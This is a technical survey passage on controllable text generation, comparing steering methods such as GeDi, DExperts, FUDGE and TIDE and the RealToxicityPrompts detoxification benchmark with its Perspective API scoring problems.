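GeDi's class probability for "superb" is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9, which is the true chance, so at $\omega = 1$ GeDi agrees with the exact rule. (This assumes $\kappa = 1$ at the first token, no filter, and equally likely positive and negative endings from this prefix.) DExperts instead multiplies by 0.36/0.04 = 9, the *odds* of a positive text, which grow without limit as the chance approaches one. No single $\alpha$ corrects this, because getting "superb" right relative to "not" takes $\alpha = 0.27$ and getting "dull" right takes 0.73. DExperts is still a workable way to combine models, and Liu and colleagues present it as a product of experts, not as Bayes' rule.

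The sentiment and topic experiments used the settings in the last two rows, where the probability of "not" is almost zero. Length normalisation weakens this effect for GeDi as the text grows. At the twentieth token of a so far neutral text, the same choice would give "superb" 0.61 and "not" 0.37 at $\omega = 30$, but the filter would then remove "not" anyway.

### Whose continuations, and which genre

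Real guides are imperfect, partly because of the text they learn from. The exact rule depends on how the base model would continue, so the training text should come from that model. Yang and Klein did this for topics and poetry, training the classifiers on 10 million texts generated by the medium-sized GPT-2 that they then steered. A program could label these texts automatically by checking whether a given word appears later or whether a line rhymes. For a third task, translating informal Spanish into more formal English, they had to use human-written sentences with formality labels, so that classifier estimates how a human writer's sentence would turn out. It also has no access to the Spanish source, which largely determines what comes next.

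The guides in GeDi and DExperts all learn from human-written text. GeDi's sentiment guide learned from IMDB film reviews, so its class probability is, strictly, an estimate of how likely a film review that starts with the given prefix is to be favourable.

A class-conditional model trained on film reviews also learns to write about films. When Krause and colleagues used theirs directly to continue the openings of book chapters, human judges thought that 55% to 65% of the results resembled film reviews. Contrasting two such models should cancel the genre, since a word like "cinematic" is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews and gets a ratio near one. This mostly worked when the same models were used as guides. The share was 2% for positive text and 7% or 16% for negative text, depending on how the guide was trained, compared with 3% for unsteered GPT-2. The 16% came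 from a guide trained purely as a language model, and one of its chapters turned into a reader's review with a "Weirdness Rating". The contrast can only remove what the two classes share, so if unfavourable reviews mention plot holes and ticket prices more often, the ratio treats those subjects as negative sentiment.

### Topic experiments

Yang and Klein repeated PPLM's topic test with the same topics, prefixes and number of texts. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared each pair of texts. To cover a list of $N$ topical words, FUDGE adds $\frac{4}{N}\sum_j \log P(w_j \text{ appears later})$ to each candidate's logit, which in effect steers the rest of the text toward including about four of the words.

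| FUDGE against | On topic: other (%) | On topic: FUDGE (%) | Fluency: other | Fluency: FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 16 | 78 | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24 | 76 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 49 | 75 | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM, no ranking | 45 | 74 | 4.05 | 4.16 |

PPLM's 45% is close to the 46.9% that the PPLM paper reported for gradients without ranking, which is reassuring because the two figures come from different annotators. FUDGE finished all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Weighted decoding, which adds a fixed bonus for listed words, was on topic as often as PPLM but tended to repeat those words, which explains its fluency score of 2.50.

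I would not read much into FUDGE's higher fluency than plain GPT-2's.

FUDGE did slightly worse than the plain model on both perplexity and an automatic grammar score, so the annotators may have rated texts as better written because they had a clear topic.

The benefit of looking ahead is clearer in poetry. Given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet, the program had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. Plain GPT-2 and PPLM never succeeded in 154 attempts each. A GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE, which used one classifier per requirement, succeeded 44% of the time. The 10 million training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so generating complete texts and keeping the best would have left almost nothing to choose from. Fluency suffered, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71.

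For GeDi's topic test, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on half of AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, and used it to steer the largest GPT-2 as it continued the openings of unrelated news stories. Annotators rated the relevance of 100 texts per topic and model from 1 to 5. Relevance rose from 1.95 to 4.41 for business, 1.31 to 3.81 for sports, 1.97 to 3.45 for science and 2.75 to 3.99 for world news. Linguistic quality, rated from 1 to 4, fell by 0.23 for business and by 0.05 for each of the other topics. A separate classifier, trained on the other half of the articles, found the requested topic in 61% of the texts when the guide was trained only as a language model and in 74% when it was also trained as a classifier.

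### Sentiment experiments

Krause and colleagues tested sentiment on 50 openings of book chapters, with two annotators rating each continuation's positivity from 1 to 5. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18. GeDi, using the guide also trained as a classifier, scored 3.65 when steering toward positive text and 1.98 when steering toward negative text. PPLM scored 3.53 and 2.62. With 50 texts per model, GeDi's lead of 0.12 on positive text could easily be chance, but its lead of 0.64 on negative text is much larger.

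Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test with prompts from ordinary web pages. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, continued each prompt 25 times, and a sentiment classifier labelled the continuations. They classed a prompt as *neutral* if 12 or 13 of its continuations were positive, *negative* if none were, and *positive* if 24 or 25 were. They trained the experts on about 4,000 film-review sentences per class. Each method then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, which the same classifier labelled.

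| Method | Neutral prompt, made positive (%) | Negative prompt, made positive (%) | Positive prompt, made negative (%) | Perplexity, positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 142 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 44 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 60.4 | 58 |
| Expert writing alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 64 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 46 |
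| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 46 |

Negative prompts are a more informative test of DExperts than neutral ones, where it seems to nearly solve the task but plain GPT-2 already scores 50%. Nearly two thirds of DExperts' continuations of negative prompts stayed negative. The positive expert alone did better, with 43.8% positive continuations, by turning whatever it was given into talk about films. DExperts cannot do that, because it picks only among tokens that are already likely under the base model, and few of those are positive after a negative prompt. Steering away from negative text without a positive expert produced only 4.4% positive continuations. Even some of these may result from how the researchers selected the prompts, because a prompt with no positive continuation in 25 tries would probably yield a few in a fresh batch.

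Liu and colleagues report that the judging classifier and DExperts' experts were trained on the same film reviews, SST-5. This overlap could have inflated DExperts' score relative to that of GeDi, whose guide was trained on IMDB. But GeDi did slightly worse when they retrained it on SST-5, so shared data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Three human judges compared each pair of continuations, and their choices supported the ranking. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they picked DExperts over plain GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and a model further trained on negative web text 62% to 78% of the time. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt. When the task was to turn negative prompts positive, DExperts beat every alternative on sentiment, fluency and relevance. As with PPLM, pairwise comparisons don't show how many of the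 texts a reader would call positive.

### Why strong control degrades text

Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 3.2$ because above that value, each gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency. All these methods face that trade-off, and the exact rule helps explain why.

In the earlier example, the word "not" had a 50% chance of a positive ending. If half its continuations are clearly positive, with a final score of 1, and the other half clearly negative, with a score of 0, raising the final scores to the 30th power leaves them unchanged, so the correct factor for "not" is still 0.5. GeDi raises the *average* to the 30th power instead, and $0.5^{30}$ is about one in a billion. This favors words that settle the outcome immediately over words that leave it open, which include most function words. Large exponents also magnify errors. If a classifier mistakenly gives 0.55 to one of two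 candidates that both deserve 0.50, an exponent of 30 makes that candidate 17 times as probable relative to the other.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, blame control that pushes equally hard at every position. With a strong push toward the military, PPLM wrote that the potato was "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon reached "war war for war". At the word after "first", plain GPT-2's leading candidates were all about food and farming. Their remedy, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength $\lambda$ at each position by

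$$f_t = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<t})$$

where $W$ is a list of words for the attribute and $\tau$ a threshold. If the base model gives those words a total probability of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05, control drops to a fifth of its normal strength; at 0.20 it is four times as strong. In the potato example, CAT-PAW let the sentence finish with "major crops" and brought in the British navy a sentence later, where the base model already had "army" and "navy" among its top candidates.

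Gu and colleagues measured the trade-off as a slope, the rise in perplexity as the classifier's probability of positive sentiment goes from 0 to 1. CAT-PAW reduced it from 137 to 57 for PPLM, 82 to 36 for GeDi, 65 to 30 for DExperts and 72 to 18 for FUDGE. The test used only two prompts, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 texts for each. At each method's best setting without CAT-PAW, the classifier gave an average probability of positive sentiment between 52% and 65%. Human judges gave averages of only 4% to 16%, on a scale from −100% (contradicts the attribute) through 0% ("nothing to do with" it) to 100%. CAT-PAW raised FUDGE's human score from 9% to 23%, the largest gain. One of the resulting texts begins "My dog died in a beautiful, easy-going way", which suggests that the classifier was rewarding positive words even where they didn't fit the prompt.

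Varying the weight by position can also enforce a hard constraint. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) raise the probability of words similar to a required keyword. They increase the weight exponentially until, near the length limit, the model has to generate the keyword itself.

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *attribute collapse* for the sudden loss of fluency beyond a critical control strength. In its example, the text so far is "The painting", and a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. GeDi's formula turns these into class probabilities of 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", so a high exponent favours "The painting good". Air-Decoding first replaces each probability $P$ with $-1/\ln P$, which changes the class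 probabilities to 0.667 and 0.460. At an exponent of 10, this reduces the advantage of "good" over "of" from about 7,000-fold to about 40-fold.

Some of that is equivalent to weaker control, since raising the exponent from 10 to 24 after the replacement restores the original advantage for these two words. But the replacement also gives rare words with a strong attribute less of a boost. A tenfold contrast between the two models yields 0.667 when the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, but only 0.556 when they are 0.0001 and 0.00001.

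Zhong and colleagues tested sentiment control on the medium-sized GPT-2, using a classifier trained on Yelp reviews as judge. Air-Decoding scored 96.8% with a perplexity of 27, DExperts 94.7% with a perplexity of 52, and GeDi 94.2% with a perplexity of 170. Human raters scored their fluency at 3.96, 3.02 and 2.60 respectively, on a scale of 1 to 5. The ranking agrees with the diagnosis, but the size of GeDi's deficit should be treated with some caution because the decoding methods differed. Zhong and colleagues sampled from the top 200 tokens for nearly all methods, whereas Krause and colleagues always took the single most probable token and penalised repetition.

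### Rewriting headlines in 2026

FUDGE's method is still used with much larger base models. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, steer a large language model to make news headlines more engaging without turning them into clickbait. One guide model scores how closely a partial headline resembles clickbait, and another scores its use of tactics such as withholding a detail or asking a question. Both are versions of BERT, a text-reading model from 2018, fine-tuned on partial headlines that were given the label of the full headline. The neutral headlines came from Reuters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one as clickbait.

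The program adds the guides' scores to the log-probability of each candidate token:

$$\log p(v \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,S_{\text{clickbait}}$$

FUDGE would add the logarithm of a probability here, which can be very negative. The clickbait score lies between 0 and 1, so at the study's setting of $\lambda_{\text{neg}} = 1$, the guide can make one candidate at most 2.7 times less probable relative to another. With FUDGE's formula, a candidate with a 99% chance of being clickbait would become 99 times less probable relative to one with a 1% chance.

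Aperstein and colleagues evaluated the guides but not the headlines generated with them. On held-out examples, the clickbait guide's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random clickbait headline above a random neutral one, was over 0.99. They expected a high score on synthetic data, but there may also be a simpler reason. Journalists wrote all the neutral examples and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the clickbait ones, so the guide could have learned to distinguish the journalists' writing from the model's.

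The study gives five examples of the rewriting but no ratings by people or a classifier. In one example, clickbait control seems to have made the headline more like clickbait. A story about Apple and encryption became "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy" without the control, but with it the headline gained the words "Behind Closed Doors" and ended in "Encryption Secrets".

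## Measuring and reducing toxicity, from 2020

PPLM's toxicity test used ten adversarial prompts and three ordinary ones. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger test, which became the usual way to compare methods of *detoxification*, or reducing toxic output.

### A hundred thousand half-sentences

Gehman and colleagues scored English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be toxic, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in total. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.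 About 22,000 of the prompts score above 0.5 on their own and count as toxic, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $M$ prompts, the two metrics are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

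The second is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

Both metrics depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, which can score far above the average. Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.90. The average is 0.084, but the maximum is 0.90, so the prompt counts toward the toxicity probability. If all 25 continuations of another prompt score 0.45, the average is more than five times as high, but the maximum is 0.45 and the prompt does not count.

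The maximum also rises with the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, a set of 25 has a 22% chance of containing a toxic one, and at 3% that chance rises to 53%. Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Under the same independence assumption, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure, so it doesn't mean that half the model's output was toxic.

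Setting the probability of every word on a list of swearwords and slurs to zero lowered the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 0.48 to 0.43. Further pretraining on non-toxic web text lowered it to 0.23, and PPLM lowered it to 0.17. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 25, PPLM's share could have been as high as 0.37, so its lead over further pretraining may be an effect of the smaller sample.

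### Five methods on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that many later papers copied. They steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. PPLM was so slow that they tested it on only 1,000 prompts. For further pretraining, they used the 150,000 web documents that Perspective rated least toxic. They ran DExperts at a control strength of 2.0, with an expert and an anti-expert fine-tuned on reader comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

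The diversity column gives the number of distinct two-word sequences in the continuations, divided by the length of the text. The perplexity comes from a larger GPT-2.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 33 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 41 | 0.86 |
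| Further pretraining | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52 | 0.80 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32 | 0.84 |

DExperts has the lowest toxicity, and its perplexity is close to that of further pretraining. If all prompts were equally risky, its toxicity probability would correspond to about one toxic continuation in 180, compared with one in 35 for plain GPT-2. The non-toxic expert alone reduced toxicity little, so most of the effect comes from the contrast with the toxic anti-expert. Even experts trained on about 650 comments reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Liu and colleagues also steered the smallest GPT-3 model, reducing its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, although OpenAI's service gave them only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

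PPLM had almost no effect here, although it had a large one in the earlier test. The different number of draws cannot explain all of the gap, since even 0.37 is well below 0.518. Liu and colleagues used a larger base model and had to retrain PPLM's classifier for it, so the settings may have suited PPLM less well, and I would not judge the method by this row.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations of 120 prompts. The judges rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by ten percentage points, and found the two about equally fluent. The difference is much smaller than in the table, but most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without steering, so two randomly chosen continuations often differ little in toxicity.

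The advantage of DExperts does not carry over evenly to other base models. *UniDetox* (2025) tested DExperts on three newer models with about 7 billion parameters each. DExperts performed poorly on OPT but better on Falcon and LLaMA 2.

The comparison is also circular. Perspective selected the documents for further pretraining and then scored the result. DExperts learned from comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition, so the text it steers away from probably resembles what Perspective scores as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found this pattern across the field, with the same tool supplying labels, filtering training text and scoring the models. This rewards a model for reproducing the tool's mistakes.

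### High scores that readers reject

Gehman and colleagues had checked Perspective against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked whether Perspective still agrees with human judgement after a model has been detoxified.

"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering with PPLM, and filtering the output. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it returned the one rated least toxic. On non-toxic prompts, this filter reduced the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05, compared with 0.25 for PPLM. Combining it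 with strict filtering of the training data reduced the probability to 0.01.

Annotators then rated 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three people judged each text. The researchers deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores and corrected for this in the averages. As the remedies lowered the average automatic score, the average human toxicity rating fell too. But among the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification, people judged most to be harmless. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30% contained the word "gay".

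This is partly to be expected when toxic text becomes rare. Gehman and colleagues treated a Perspective score as a probability, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 3% of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 3/97, which leaves a 22% chance. At 0.3%, the chance is under 3%. This assumes that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in both collections, and that harmless texts do too. The benchmark makes the problem worse by taking the maximum of 25 scores, which, like best-of-N in reverse, picks out the texts whose toxicity the classifier is most likely to overrate.

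Short continuations also add errors, because cutting a text off after 20 tokens can split a harmless word and leave a swearword at the end. Welbl and colleagues had people rate longer texts that ended with a complete sentence, and the human ratings tended to agree more with Perspective's scores as the texts got longer.

### Text by and about minorities

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was uneven. Welbl and colleagues found that after filtering, the *loss*, the average negative log-probability per token, rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors, and more for sentences about Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what they called "white-aligned English".

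A small change in loss does not prove that a method is fair, however. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$. Filtering then multiplies the probability of any text by at least $\epsilon$, so the loss on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that let through only one in 100 of the texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046 nats per token. The unfiltered model's loss was about 2.4, so the filter would barely change the measured loss even though it removed almost all texts about women from the output.

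Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested plug-in steering more directly. They detoxified the medium-sized GPT-2 with each of four methods: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs. They measured the perplexity of the steered models on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention a minority identity.

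For GeDi, the perplexity gap between dialects grew with control strength. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting in the test, the ratio was about 400. This does not mean that the text was 400 times worse, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives even a few words almost no probability. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

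The human test is easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues took 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English, cut them in half and had the models continue them. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but topicality, fluency and style got worse by more when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with the white-aligned ones.

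The likely cause is the labelled data. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and steering then pushes the model away from both. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but its experts were trained on the same Jigsaw competition data, so it is probably affected too.

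Automatic scores can also exaggerate differences between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their detoxified model with tweets, Perspective gave toxicity probabilities of 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 texts per dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

### A yardstick that changed, and its closure

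Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts again in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.)

Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. For example, the toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Prompts containing words such as "black" and "white" were also common among those that moved from toxic to non-toxic, so the newer version may make fewer of the identity errors that Welbl and colleagues found. But even though the classifier improved, its old and new scores can't be compared. A new method scored in 2023 would look better than one scored in 2020 even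 if both produced the same text.

This had already affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept the toxicity score each model received when it joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored texts of its 37 models, and 24 models changed rank on the main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

They also rescored the outputs from Liu and colleagues' comparison and from UDDIA, a late-2022 detoxification method whose paper had reused the older baseline scores. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of publication, although the outputs being scored were the same. Most of the older methods kept their relative positions, but further pretraining compared better with the other methods than before, and UDDIA compared worse. The ordering in the table above is therefore more reliable than its absolute values.

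Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts, record the date of scoring, and rescore all methods together. Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

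One replacement for Perspective is Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of it, which avoids unannounced updates but does not remove biases learned from the labels. So far, at least one 2026 study has used Detoxify as a second measure while still relying mainly on Perspective.

### Steering through the prompt's embeddings, 2026

That study, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, introduces a method called TIDE. Before a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. TIDE changes these numbers slightly until the model's continuation gets a low toxicity score. PPLM also changes what the model computes from the earlier text, but it needs gradients from inside the model. TIDE estimates a gradient by trial and error:

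1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.
2. The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the prompt's embeddings, depending on the model, and adds different random noise to each. The model continues every copy, and Perspective scores the results.
3. The program averages the noise patterns, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, and limits how far their direction can drift from the original.
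5. It stops once the new continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

Let $X$ be the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ the noise patterns and $\mu$ the size of the noise. The estimate in the third step is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

The program works without access to the model's logits or weights, but it must feed in altered embeddings, which rules out services that accept only text. The changes are small enough that converting the embeddings back to the nearest tokens always recovered the original prompt.

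Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, and rescored all competing methods. Their main benchmark was a set of 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each. They sampled at a *temperature* of 0.1, which means they divided the logits by 0.1, so the model chose its most probable token nearly every time. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large. RAD is a decoding method that reweights tokens with a reward model. A larger $\beta$ here means stronger control.

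| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.591 | 63.9 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0 | 7.5 |
| RAD, $\beta = 50$ | 0.209 | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| RAD, $\beta = 100$ | 0.134 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

DExperts, which clearly performed best in 2021, barely helps here, plausibly because of the low temperature. When one token has almost all the probability, a moderate correction rarely changes which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias give this explanation for the failure of another decoding method in their test.

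TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the method keeps searching until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and Perspective also scores the final result. Detoxify provides a fairer check. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.114, against 0.121 for RAD at similar perplexity. The gap was similarly small on Llama (0.123 against 0.127), clearer on Gemma (0.112 against 0.145) and large on Qwen (0.091 against 0.237).

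TIDE is also slower than RAD, averaging 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and 9.0 on Llama, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 for RAD. Half of the Llama prompts finished within 3.3 seconds, but a few difficult ones needed many more rounds. However, TIDE doesn't require training a reward model.

At a temperature of 1.0, two continuations of the same prompt can differ widely, so a single score is a poor measure of the embeddings. TIDE therefore averages the scores of eight continuations for every copy. With 25 final texts per prompt, or about 30,000 per model, Saglam and Kalogerias report no toxic text for GPT-2 Large or Qwen. This is surprising, because individual texts can score above 0.5 even when the average is below it. For GPT-2, perplexity was 14.0, compared with 7.7 without steering and 12.2 for RAD at its strongest setting.

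The comparison leaves out best-of-N sampling with Perspective as the scorer. At the higher temperature, TIDE generates 72 continuations per round and needs 2.2 rounds on average for GPT-2, or about 160 continuations per prompt. Drawing 160 ordinary continuations and keeping the one with the lowest score would use the same information without changing the embeddings. Given how much Welbl and colleagues achieved with four draws, this might work as well as TIDE.

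## Scoring whole texts: energy models, from 2020

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all rely on extra models that can score unfinished text, which developers have to train for each attribute. A method that scores only finished texts doesn't need these models. Its score can come from a sentiment classifier that someone else trained, a count of words on a list, or a measure of how much a rewritten sentence differs from the original. The scorer can even be a black box that gives the program only a number.

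The scores add up to a single energy, and the difficulty then lies in sampling from it.

### A learned correction to the base model

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used an energy to make generated text more like human writing in general. They kept the base model $p(x)$ fixed and multiplied in a learned correction:

$$p_\theta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-E_\theta(x)}$$

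The energy is *residual* because it only has to capture what the base model gets wrong. To train it, the researchers took 120 tokens of real text and collected two kinds of continuation, each 40 tokens long: the real one and several by the base model. A network reads the whole text and learns to tell the two kinds apart by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{human}} \log\frac{1}{1+e^{E_\theta(x)}} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-E_\theta(x)}}$$

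This is *noise-contrastive estimation*, with the base model's text as the noise. The first fraction is the network's probability that a human wrote the text. With equal numbers of human and model texts, the best possible network outputs $p_{\text{human}}(x)/(p_{\text{human}}(x) + p(x))$. Setting the two fractions equal gives $e^{-E_\theta(x)} = p_{\text{human}}(x)/p(x)$, so multiplying $p(x)$ by $e^{-E_\theta(x)}$ recovers the distribution of human text. If the network assigns an 80% probability that a human wrote a text, the correction multiplies that text's probability by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

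To generate text, the program draws 10,000 continuations from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{-E_\theta(x)}$. This is soft best-of-n sampling with the negative energy as the score.

On news articles, a base model with 203 million parameters had a perplexity of 17.6. Adding an energy network with 125 million parameters lowered it to 14.6, while an ordinary language model with 408 million parameters reached only 15.7. The energy model's perplexity is an estimate because it depends on $Z$, which the researchers approximated from 100,000 samples. They could compute the exact perplexity only for the last token, where it agreed with the estimate.

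Human judges compared continuations of 333 prefixes. The energy model's continuation won more votes than the base model's in 56% of comparisons, or 59% with a larger network pretrained on additional text. The 408-million-parameter model's perplexity was almost two points lower than the base model's, but the judges did not clearly prefer its continuations.

Deng and colleagues warn that the method needs a strong base model. A weak one limits what resampling can select from. It also makes the training too easy, because the network can recognise generated text by its obvious flaws and learns little about good writing. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applied the same training to a model that fills in many tokens at once, where the energy is meant to capture how those tokens depend on one another.

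### Requirements on averages

Generation with Distributional Control, a method by Khalifa and colleagues, can combine requirements on every text with requirements on the average across texts. For example, a user could ask for biographies that are all about scientists, half of whom are women.

Their test case was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The distribution closest to the base model in which half the biographies are about women multiplies each text's probability by $e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. The weight $\lambda$ can be calculated by hand. Biographies of women must become $0.926/0.074 \approx 12.5$ times as probable relative to the others, so $\lambda \approx 2.5$. The divergence from the base model is about 0.65 nats. When several requirements overlap, the weights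 can't be calculated this way, so the program fits them all together on a batch of samples. Making every text meet a requirement would take an infinite weight, so the program uses a large one instead.

To generate text, Khalifa and colleagues trained a new model $\pi_\theta$ to imitate the fitted target:

1. The program draws a text $x$ from a proposal model $q$, which at the start is the base model.
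2. It changes the new model's parameters so that $x$ becomes more probable, by an amount proportional to $P(x)/q(x)$, where $P(x) = p(x)\,e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(x)}$ is the target before normalisation.
3. At intervals it checks whether the new model is closer to the target than $q$ is. If so, the new model becomes the proposal.

The third step matters most for rare attributes, because if the base model almost never generates a suitable text, the new model has almost nothing to learn from.

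| Request | Feature | Before (%) | Requested (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5 | 40 | 20.1 |
| | Art | 10.9 | 40 | 31.6 |
| | Business | 10.9 | 10 | 10.2 |
| | Sports | 19.5 | 10 | 11.9 |
| Only athletes, half women | Sports | 17.5 | 100 | 92.9 |
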